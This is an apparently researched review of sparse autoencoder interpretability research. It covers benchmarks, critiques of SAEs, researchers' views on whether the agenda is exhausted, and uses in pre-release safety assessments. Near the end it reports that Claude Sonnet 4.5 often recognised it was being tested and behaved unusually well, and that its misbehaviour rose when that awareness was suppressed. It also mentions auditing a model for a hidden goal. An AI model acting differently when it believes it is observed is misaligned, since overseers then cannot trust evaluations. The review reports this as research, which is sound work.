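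| BatchTopK | December 2024 | None for its main SAEs | An independent researcher and a doctoral student, through MATS |
| Weak steering | January 2025 | Gemma Scope and its labels | A Stanford group |
| Weak probing | February 2025 | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, Neuronpedia, SAEBench | MIT researchers, through MATS |
| No single correct dictionary | February 2025 | Two Gemma Scope SAEs, Neuronpedia | A doctoral student and an independent researcher |
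| Matryoshka SAEs | March 2025 | SAEBench | Researchers with small grants |
| Weak detection of harmful intent | March 2025 | Gemma Scope, with further training | Google DeepMind staff |
| Low sensitivity | 2025 | Gemma Scope, SAEBench | A high-school student |

Junior, independent or programme researchers led seven of the nine projects. All four comparisons with simpler methods came out within about eight months of Gemma Scope's release. A defender of easy entry could therefore argue that the surge in papers partly corrected itself, because the same tools made it easier both to produce weak papers and to test the method's claims.

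The studies of faults best show the value of open dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues could claim that absorption was everywhere because they had hundreds of dictionaries to check, far more than a student team could have trained. If they had trained three and found the fault in each, specialists could reasonably have blamed their training. Tian and colleagues needed dictionaries of many sizes to show that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Beginners also risk less by criticising a popular method, and finding a fault in a famous dictionary is a good way to get noticed.

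But these nine papers are among the best known, so they are weak evidence about the typical one. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, they knew of only two. One was the unlearning paper, and the other had found SAE latents worse than neurons at separating facts about geography. By then, at least two dozen of the SAE studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues had appeared, after correction for conference delays. If the field were correcting itself through the number of studies, it should have produced more failures by that point, or at least published more of them. Smith and colleagues released their results as informal notes because they didn't think they would suit a paper, and other teams may not have released similar results at all.

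A few well-designed comparisons could probably have reached much the same conclusion sooner. Linear probes have been in use since at least 2016, and Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries were freely available from February 2024. A small team could have compared the two on a hundred datasets that spring. The result would have been less convincing, since enthusiasts could have blamed the old model or the early dictionaries. Gemma Scope made that objection harder to sustain. This is a reason to release good dictionaries, but it doesn't show that hundreds of papers were needed.

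Not every early comparison would have been enough, either. Anthropic's test on a single dataset slightly favoured SAEs, and one paper overturned that result by using many datasets and a stronger baseline. Ten more papers that each used one dataset and a weak baseline might have made SAEs look better than they were.

Experienced mentors also played a large part in the correction. Neel Nanda is an author of five of the nine works in the table, including the probing study and the harmful-intent study, and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind worked on the unlearning paper and the harmful-intent study. People who had put a lot of work into SAEs deserve credit for testing them so hard. The correction looks more like a few experts directing capable newcomers towards good tests than like a crowd finding the truth by itself. Easy entry still helped, because it gave the mentors more people to run the experiments.

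The Stanford group reached a similar verdict without those mentors, but it used their dictionaries. All four comparisons relied mainly on Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, and only Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests with another released suite, so a weakness in Gemma Scope could have counted against the method in all four.

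## Could the shared dictionaries and benchmarks cause the apparent plateau?

Researchers who share tools can also get stuck on the same limitations. A linguist studying tense and a safety researcher studying refusal will both have trouble if the SAE they downloaded has no good latent for what they're studying. This differs from saturation because there may be plenty left to find, and from crowding because the teams may be asking quite different questions.

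In an invented example, ten teams try SAEs on ten different tasks. A sound dictionary gives each team a 50% chance of success, but one dictionary in ten has a defect that ruins every task. If each team has its own dictionary, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 400. If they all share one dictionary, that chance is about 1 in 10. Ten failures are therefore much weaker evidence against SAEs when the teams share a dictionary.

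### Working where the weights are

Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which the main SAELens example uses, is also a common choice among researchers who train their own SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on it and on one layer of a small Pythia model for *SAEBench*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* because the Matryoshka team had used it, but also checked another layer and a Llama model. Using the same layer makes results easy to compare, but any oddity of that layer will affect all of them.

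People who rely on published weights have less choice. When Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) built *CLaS-Bench*, a test of steering in 32 languages, they found SAEs for only five layers of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and none for their other model, Aya Expanse 8B, which was built for multilingual use. The SAE method scored 42.3, half the direct method's 84.5, on a measure that combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is.

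The two methods are closely related. The direct method steers with the difference in average activation between the target and source languages. The SAE method does the same subtraction with latents, then decodes the result. Because decoding is linear, the two directions differ only by what the SAE fails to reconstruct:

SAE direction = direct direction − difference in average reconstruction error

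At the same layer, a perfect SAE would therefore push the model in the same direction as the direct method. The gap must come from language information that these SAEs missed, from the choice of layer, or from the strength of the push.

Information missing from the shared dictionaries is a plausible cause of the apparent plateau. SAE steering scored 85.4 for Chinese but 10.0 for Japanese and 11.3 for Vietnamese, while the direct method scored at least 84 for all three. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs' training data may not have covered every language well. That would be a fault in these particular dictionaries, and training new ones on more languages could fix it.

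The strengths are also hard to compare. The direct method sets the length of its push in the model's activations, while the SAE method sets it in the latents, before decoding, so a strength of 5 can mean different things for the two methods. The paper's main text gives 15 as the best strength for SAE steering, but its appendix lists 5 as the selected value. On average, the SAE method produced the right language only 29.5% of the time, although its answers scored 74.3 out of 100 for relevance. The model therefore often gave relevant answers in the wrong language, as one would expect if the push was too weak.

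The choice of layer probably matters less. An SAE was available for layer 20, where the direct method worked best, but SAE steering did better at layer 25. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the direct method, as the team used it, did better on the benchmark, but that this doesn't show the SAE caused the gap.

### Chat dictionaries without chat replies

Google DeepMind found a defect in its own dictionaries. It had trained Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model on general text formatted as though a user had typed it, with none of the model's replies to users. Smith and colleagues investigated this only after disappointing results in their test on harmful requests. Anyone else who used these SAEs for a chat task would have had the same problem, and might have blamed the method.

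The team trained the released SAEs further on chat replies, and also trained new ones on data that included replies from the start. Both improved the detection of harmful requests by about the same amount, but neither matched the linear probe. Adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data made no difference that the team could distinguish from noise.

The dictionary therefore caused part of the original failure. But a linear probe still performed worse on unfamiliar prompts when it used the SAE's reconstructions, and further training recovered only about a fifth of that loss. The extra training was short compared with the original run, so more might have helped, but new SAEs trained with chat data from the start did no better. Smith and colleagues concede that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

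### What SAEBench measures

Before SAEBench (Karvonen et al.), most papers on SAE design mostly measured how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. SAEBench compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but did best on five of the eight metrics. Researchers who judged designs only by reconstruction could have rejected one of the most useful improvements of the period.

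SAEBench soon became the standard test, so its faults affect nearly everyone who designs SAEs. Chanin (2026) checked most of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

| Metric | What a high score should mean | Result of Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The SAE's output can replace the activation with little loss | Separates similar SAEs, but doesn't test meaning |
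| Automated interpretability | A description predicts which texts activate a latent | Steady on repeat runs, but can't separate similar SAEs |
| Sparse probing | A few latents are enough to identify a concept | Most reliable in a newer version with 113 datasets |
| RAVEL | Editing latents can change Paris's country but not its language | Overall score fairly reliable, one component noisy |
| Absorption | General latents have few unexplained gaps | Not audited |
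| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes dangerous knowledge and little else | Not audited |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing gender latents stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess professions | Unreliable |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the latents for one profession affects only the probe for that profession | Unreliable |

### Scores that fall as an SAE improves

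Chanin first scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any variation had to come from the metric. On the newer version of sparse probing with five latents, a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs is large enough to trust. On TPP with 50 latents removed, the difference has to be at least 0.083, which is almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

He then trained four SAEs and scored them repeatedly during training. Scores should generally rise as an SAE learns, but SCR and TPP scores measured with 500 latents removed fell as training went on. For two of the four, SCR also fell at its standard setting of ten latents.

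Finally, Chanin scored 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations whose true directions he knew, along with a perfect SAE built from those directions. On SCR's standard setting, 11 of the 35 scored higher than the perfect one. Scores on TPP's standard setting had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. This test depends on an artificial dataset that Chanin helped to design, but the other two used a real language model.

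Matryoshka SAEs did best on five metrics, including the two that Chanin tells researchers to avoid. Their advantage is probably still real, because they also learned the most accurate directions on the artificial data.

Small differences between SAEs are a bigger problem for designers. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training runs for each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the other scores, a different version won in each set of training runs. The four versions may have been almost equally good, in which case most metrics should show little difference, but a researcher who ran the benchmark once would still have seen one version score highest.

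Noise like this can make scores appear to plateau even while designs are improving. Suppose several teams each find a change that raises a score by 0.01, but researchers can trust only differences of at least 0.035, as with the original sparse probing test on one latent. Each team would see no clear gain and might drop its change, even though four such changes together would be detectable. Averaging about 12 repeat tests would reduce the threshold to 0.01, but it wouldn't remove the variation between training runs.

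More datasets would help too. The newer version of sparse probing uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, while the original used five. SCR and TPP use only two each. Collecting good datasets is slow, but newcomers could do it without training an SAE.

### Random models with readable latents

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) is a later version of the paper on random weights mentioned in the first section. The researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models of several sizes with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored automated descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE.

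In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the descriptions scored about as well for random weights as for trained ones. As a control, the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the descriptions then scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the two were easy to tell apart in a one-layer model.

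Even a network with random weights produces related activations each time the same word appears, so an SAE can learn latents for single words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to activate on only one or a few different tokens. In the trained models, latents from later layers activated on a wider range of tokens.

Garriga-Alonso thinks the result mostly shows that "auto-interpretability is still pretty bad", and expects it to improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions. The difference in the range of tokens supports him, because the SAEs had captured something about the trained models that the scores didn't measure. But better descriptions may not be enough, because "activates on the word *table*" could accurately describe a latent from a random model and would deserve a high score. Researchers also need to measure whether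 a latent reflects anything the model has learned, which is why Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random models.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted parts of the SAE to random values. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Poor automated descriptions can't easily explain the whole result, since probing and editing don't use them.

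One of the restrictions was fairly loose, though. It required each dictionary direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Under this rule, a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. An SAE trained this way is far from random, so its high scores are weaker evidence against the metrics than they seem.

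### Testing against known answers

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the artificial benchmark on which Claude improved SAE designs. The benchmark avoids these problems because the right answers are known. Its standard dataset packs 16,384 concepts into 768 numbers. Many of the concepts form hierarchies, so "golden retriever", for example, can be active only if "dog" is. Others tend to appear together. The dataset reproduces several results from real language models, including the advantage of linear probes over SAEs.

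It also exposed a fault that did not show up in reconstruction scores. SAEs based on matching pursuit used the accidental overlap between directions to reconstruct the activations well, but they learned the underlying concepts poorly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. Every concept in it is a direction, as SAE designers assume, so a design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model. None of the designs they tested got a perfect score.

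Results were much worse than SynthSAEBench's on the artificial data made by Korznikov and colleagues, which had 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions. When some concepts were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs found only 7–9% of all the concepts, despite explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Korznikov and colleagues counted every concept, while SynthSAEBench's main scores measure how well each of an SAE's 4,096 latents matches a concept, so those scores don't fall when no latent covers a rare concept.

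Claude's gains on SynthSAEBench suggest that progress can be quick with a precise test. Chanin couldn't confirm those gains on a real language model. They may exist only on artificial data, or they may carry over to real models but be too small for current benchmarks to detect.

SynthSAEBench could also limit the whole field if everyone adopts it. Garriga-Alonso himself suggests that real models may represent concepts as points between typical examples rather than as single directions. If so, an SAE could score perfectly on the benchmark's artificial data and still fail on a real model.

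### What would show that the tools were the problem?

Better tools should restart progress on tasks where SAEs have failed if the shared ones are causing the plateau, but will only measure the same failures more accurately if the idea behind SAEs is exhausted.

The evidence so far is mixed. Retraining on chat data helped, but not enough. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests with SAEs for a Llama model and still found no overall advantage, which Gemma Scope can't easily explain. Jørgensen and Hansen made SAE steering much more competitive by selecting latents differently, without training better dictionaries.

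A clearer test would fix the task, baseline and scoring method in advance, then change only the dictionary. For CLaS-Bench, someone could train several SAEs for layer 20 on text in all 32 languages and adjust the strengths so that both methods move the activations equally far. If the SAE score rose from 42 to about 80, the old dictionaries or settings probably caused the low score. Even then, SAEs would only have matched the simpler, direct method. To show further promise, they would have to do something that method can't.

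A new metric needs a similar test, because researchers may otherwise only get better at raising the score. Designs that score higher on it should also do better on a task outside the benchmark, such as finding an unknown fault in a dataset.

Researchers also need to make these predictions before seeing the results, because afterward someone can always blame a failure on the wrong layer, old training data or a noisy benchmark, and there will always be a better dictionary to try. Each time a new dictionary fixes a known defect without changing the gap to simpler methods, blaming the dictionary should become less convincing.

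## Do researchers think the agenda is exhausted?

Hardly any of the prominent researchers who have turned away from SAEs say the useful results have run out. Most say the method fell short of their hopes, and some add that too many people were writing similar papers about it. Many useful results could remain even if both complaints are right.

### Google DeepMind lowers the priority

When Smith and colleagues published their disappointing results on harmful requests in March 2025, they also announced that their team would do less SAE research. They speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". Researchers had hoped that a little more work on SAEs would make whole models readable, which would have helped with almost everything else in interpretability. Even a small chance of success could justify a lot of work. The team no longer thought this goal was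 achievable, so the amount of work looked too high.

That judgement concerns what the work was likely to achieve, so it could be right even if every SAE project had addressed a different question. The team didn't think SAE research was finished either. It asked for fewer attempts to slightly reduce reconstruction error and more work on why SAEs fail at practical tasks. In its view, a good project means finding the cause of a known fault, trying a fix and checking whether the fault has shrunk, and Matryoshka SAEs were an encouraging example.

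Smith and colleagues also wondered whether someone could train acceptable SAEs with much less compute, or get similar results from other ways of grouping activations. This makes sense if an SAE is mainly a source of ideas to test, since it then doesn't have to be as accurate as a complete map of a model's concepts. The team moved on to comparing versions of a model, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. It said it could imagine returning to SAEs if someone made real progress on their main faults.

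By the end of 2025, the team had become more critical of its own methods. It thought that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs could make models readable, because it had judged its progress by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. It learned far more once it tried practical tasks. If that is right, some of the slow progress came from measuring the wrong thing and doesn't show that the agenda is exhausted.

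### Did the test suit the method?

Marks, who works at Anthropic, had objected that even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, and he drew a different lesson from the result. He argued that when a method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, people should mostly conclude that they need interpretability in general less than they thought. He counts a linear probe as an outside method if researchers use it only as a classifier. Nanda counts probes as interpretability because they check for a concept inside the model, so the probe's near-perfect score is good news for interpretability by his definition but bad news by Marks's.

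Marks also described a test he would consider fairer. The Google DeepMind team had used a statistical procedure to choose the latents for its probes. Marks would instead have a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier could use. The test would then depend on the latents being readable, which is the main thing an SAE offers that a probe doesn't. Smith and colleagues had considered something similar, but thought they had in effect already done it when they used latents to clean up the data for both methods.

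Nanda replied that the probing test was only one of his reasons. Other practical tests had failed too, researchers kept finding new faults, and most of the successes seemed contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". His team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. One researcher on the project had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole and now worked on other things.

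The exchange made Marks realise how much people's verdicts depended on what they had wanted from SAEs. Many had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", listing everything a model represents and checking that none of it is dangerous. That requires a nearly complete and accurate dictionary, so he thought its supporters had good reason to be disappointed. He had never expected that much. He treated SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering loosely connected to the model's workings, and thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, a vague version should be useful already.

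He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the value lay in supervising part of a model's reasoning when no available data isolates that part. For example, one model might tell people what it believes, while another tells them what they already believe. The two give the same answer whenever the person is right, so human-labelled examples can't easily separate them. An SAE might be able to separate them if it has a latent for each kind of reasoning. But the lack of good data also makes such tasks hard to score, so there is little evidence yet for or against his view.

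### Nanda on fads and popularity

In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda said SAEs had been a craze for most of 2024. He called them "a fairly useful tool" that had received more attention than it deserved. He admitted writing his team's announcement "slightly provocatively" to speed up the change, and said people had often misread it as a claim that SAEs don't work. He thought the field had already corrected itself a fair amount.

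In his favourite success, several teams tried to discover a goal that Marks and his colleagues had hidden in a model. One of the teams with an SAE won, and one of its members finished the task alone before the others had started work. He also praised a study of why people click on some newspaper headlines and not others, in which SAEs suggested better explanations than established methods did, and at lower cost. In both cases the researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for. When they do know, he said, they can usually collect examples and train a probe instead.

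By September 2025 he was telling newcomers that the field was at "the tail end of a fad" of incremental SAE research. He meant small design changes, first demonstrations that SAEs can be applied to something, and papers that pick a task just to see how SAEs do on it, including some of his own papers. He thought this work had made sense when SAEs might still transform the field and each new paper helped show whether they would, but that it no longer did.

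Nanda comes closest to saying that useful results have run out, but he says it only about incremental papers. He still encouraged people to trace circuits with attribution graphs, fix conceptual faults in SAEs, and use SAEs as one tool in a larger investigation. He also wanted really different ways of learning a dictionary, such as Leask's faster alternative to SAEs. A student who followed this advice could spend years on SAEs and closely related methods without writing a paper Nanda would call incremental.

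In the interview, he also argued that newcomers to AI safety were too concentrated in interpretability. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised the view as "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". Nanda gave several reasons for the popularity:

- Interpretability is "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so appealing that technical people find it hard to leave alone.
- It has better teaching materials than newer subjects such as AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users.
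- A beginner needs little computing power and can get results quickly.
- Its researchers are unusually good at publicity, and demonstrations like Golden Gate Claude spread much further than the caveats.

These reasons would all attract just as many people whether the subject had many undiscovered results or almost none. The second and third are also similar to the reasons SAE research is easy to enter, so Nanda's account fits crowding much better than saturation.

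In the same interview, Nanda still invited listeners to apply to work with him through MATS, where he had already supervised about 50 people. He wants AI safety as a whole to grow, and thinks some people are much better suited to interpretability than to anything else. He would rather newcomers with no strong preference chose a more neglected subject, and mentioned with approval that one of his former scholars, Cody Rushing, now works on AI control. But because he is a popular mentor, he is likely to attract more applicants to interpretability even while saying it has too many.

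### Too gloomy, or not gloomy enough?

Dan Hendrycks, who helped to develop a rival approach called representation engineering, is much harsher. Representation engineering involves finding patterns across a model's activity that correspond to broad traits such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening them to change the model's behaviour. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum discussion of one of his articles, quotes him as writing that the returns from interpretability "have been roughly nonexistent" despite a decade of substantial effort. If he is right, useful results can't have run out, because there were hardly any to begin with. The auditing exercise and the faulty dataset labels found with SAEs are evidence against the strongest version of his claim, though someone could reasonably call them a small return on so much work.

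A commenter in that discussion defended further investment in SAEs but was just as selective as Nanda. The commenter had little interest in a common type of paper, which applies SAEs to one more model or field, or to a problem without any baseline. The commenter preferred projects that would repair known faults, compare SAEs with strong alternatives, or use them to test whether models really represent concepts as directions.

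Garriga-Alonso calls the reaction against SAEs "an overcorrection". After the excitement of 2024, people told him that SAEs don't work and implied that he should study something else. He admits that SAEs hadn't helped his own research, which was on small networks that he could analyse by hand.

His main argument is that nobody can fully understand a language model without finding the concepts it uses, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and he puts the variance they explain at about 80%, but researchers can allow for this when they trace a computation by adding an "error node" that contains everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the error node matters a great deal for the model's answer, they know that the latents don't explain the answer well, and if it hardly matters, the missing 20% does no harm in that case.

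He also lists designs to try. An SAE could use earlier tokens to help decide which latents should be active on the current one, perhaps by borrowing the model's own attention weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that turn out well, could select the latents. Another design would keep adding latents and aggressively remove those that contribute too little. These are guesses, but having so many untried designs gives him reason to doubt that the field has run out of things to do.

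The argument that researchers must keep trying until SAEs work is weaker for people who don't need full understanding. Nanda no longer thinks full understanding is achievable, and Marks doubts that it would be worth much more than a rough picture, so neither has to accept the argument. Nanda had also heard people predict that SAEs would match probes within a year and far outperform them a year later. He called this "kind of an unfalsifiable position", though he conceded that it could be true. Garriga-Alonso's forecast that SAEs will work "quite well in the future" has the same problem because it gives no date or test.

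### From activations to weights

Lee Sharkey helped start this line of research. He led Conjecture's interim report in 2022 and supervised Cunningham and colleagues' paper the following year. By June 2025, when he appeared on the AXRP podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, he was at Goodfire, working on a method that breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations.

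Sharkey (2025) explained the change the same month in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, using the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific change. In Kuhn's account, researchers solve puzzles within an accepted set of ideas until there are too many puzzles those ideas can't solve. They then start to question the ideas, a stage Kuhn called crisis, and eventually adopt new ones. Sharkey thought SAE research had reached this stage, and that the results from Smith and colleagues had finally triggered it.

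His unsolved puzzles are mostly theoretical. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature, the thing a latent is supposed to capture. Small dictionaries miss concepts, while large ones split them into pieces or absorb one into another. Researchers also have no agreed way to describe a concept spread over several layers. He doesn't mention having too many competitors. A field in this kind of crisis has more open questions than its methods can answer, so its agenda is far from exhausted. He also wrote that there was "still real progress to be made" with the existing methods.

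The new approach, called parameter decomposition, is based on the idea that a model doesn't use all of its knowledge at once. If some part of the weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that part should make no difference to how the model processes a sentence about tax law. The method looks for components that add up exactly to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed as rarely as possible.

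In an invented example, a weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) is the sum of component A, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and component B, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). For the input (3, 0), the full matrix and A alone both give (6, 0), so B is unnecessary for that input. For the input (0, 4), the full matrix gives (4, 4), which comes entirely from B.

Sharkey expects this to prevent absorption because the components have to add up to weights that are already fixed. An SAE can learn another narrow latent, such as the one for the word "short", whenever that makes the activations sparser. Weight components are much more constrained and can't leave out any part of the weights.

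In 2025 the method was still too fragile for full language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a new version to a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its co-authors include Sharkey and Bart Bussmann, who had led the work on BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For each input, the new version removes the components that seem unnecessary, in whatever combination does the most damage. This catches a mistake that a gentler test could miss. If two components cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged and makes both look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the output.

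Bushnaq and colleagues found components that were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents and less prone to splitting. They also used their understanding of the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. But their model is only about the size of Pythia-70M, which Cunningham and colleagues studied with SAEs in 2023. The largest model in Gemma Scope 2 is about 400 times bigger. Parameter decomposition is now roughly where SAEs were when people first got excited about them, and it could disappoint in the same way. Interest in it is growing, though. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) proposes a more scalable form that is tied to activations, and cites both of Bussmann's SAE designs.

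### Three different complaints

| Who | When | Have useful results run out? | Did SAEs fall short of early hopes? | Are too many people doing similar work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's team | March 2025 | No | Yes, its main complaint | Too much work overall, especially on reconstruction |
| Marks | March 2025 | No | Yes, for those who wanted a complete list of concepts | Not his complaint, but many chose the wrong tasks |
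| Sharkey | June 2025 | No | Yes, for theoretical reasons | Not his complaint |
| Nanda | July to September 2025 | Only for incremental papers | Yes | Yes |
| Hendrycks | 2025 | There were hardly any | Yes | Too much work on interpretability overall |
| Garriga-Alonso | 2025 or later | No | So far | No, people are giving up too soon |

A few well-known people can't speak for everyone who uses SAEs, and most of them have something at stake. Sharkey and Hendrycks each promote an alternative, while Marks works for a company that has invested heavily in SAEs. Criticism from Nanda's team is more credible because the team built Gemma Scope and had good reason to defend it. Linguists who find an SAE dictionary useful and students who moved on after one paper are much less likely to publish an opinion of the whole field.

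### What the laboratories did next

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after it lowered the priority of SAEs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that the team had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". But the team had dealt with two of the faults it had complained about. Google DeepMind says the new SAEs use Matryoshka training, and that each SAE for a base model has a version trained further for the chat model.

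The team probably would not have trained such a large new set of SAEs if it thought they had nothing left to offer. The release was mainly for other people's research, so it shows that the team expected outsiders to find the SAEs useful, not that it had changed its own plans. The release also included transcoders, which Smith and colleagues had said in March were, like SAEs, unlikely to transform the field any time soon. This fits Nanda's description of SAEs as a useful tool that had received too much attention.

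Anthropic went further in the same direction within days of the announcement in March 2025, when it published attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders. These transcoders are closely related to SAEs, and each of their latents can affect several later layers. In one experiment, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they weakened its latents for Texas and strengthened latents for China, the model answered Beijing instead of Austin.

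The commenter in *SAE vs. RepE* who had defended SAE research noticed a weakness in this experiment. The researchers had multiplied the China latents by eight and the Texas latents by minus two. If the Texas latents had contained the whole concept and nothing else, setting them to zero should have been enough. The commenter admired the paper and considered it careful, but concluded that the latents hadn't separated the concepts cleanly. Transcoders therefore had some of the imprecision that people disliked in SAEs, but Anthropic still found them useful.

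By 2026 Anthropic was using SAEs to examine new models before releasing them. In the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published alongside the model, Anthropic lists three "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in its safety assessment: SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). In April, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on that model, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through it. The latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and the researchers used gradients to estimate which of them had influenced the model's behaviour.

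Using SAEs to assess a model's safety before release is better evidence of their continuing value than another published paper. People who have to decide whether a model is safe to release need an answer and have little reason to use a method just because it's fashionable. They are also looking for problems they may not have anticipated, a task at which Nanda and others expect SAEs to do well. But Anthropic has spent years on this research and may want to showcase it, and using an SAE in an assessment doesn't prove that other tools would have missed anything.

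In earlier tests by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested and behaved unusually well. When researchers reduced this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Nanda's team pointed out that SAEs had not beaten this simpler method, despite all the work that had gone into them.

Anthropic has also begun to explore methods other than SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) credits SAEs and attribution graphs with having "taught us a great deal", but says that their output is still complex and needs interpreting. It introduces a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. If the tool works well enough, researchers may stop using SAEs while the dictionaries still contain plenty to find. A fall in the number of SAE papers would then be weak evidence of saturation.

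There was no sign of such a fall by the autumn of 2026. In August, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used TopK SAEs to study how models reason, and in October, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) returned to the older question of how well researchers can recover a model's features. At ICML that year, Korznikov and colleagues wrote of "a growing number of negative results" and doubted whether SAEs find meaningful features at all, while Chanin called SAEs "a core interpretability tool", though he criticized their benchmarks.
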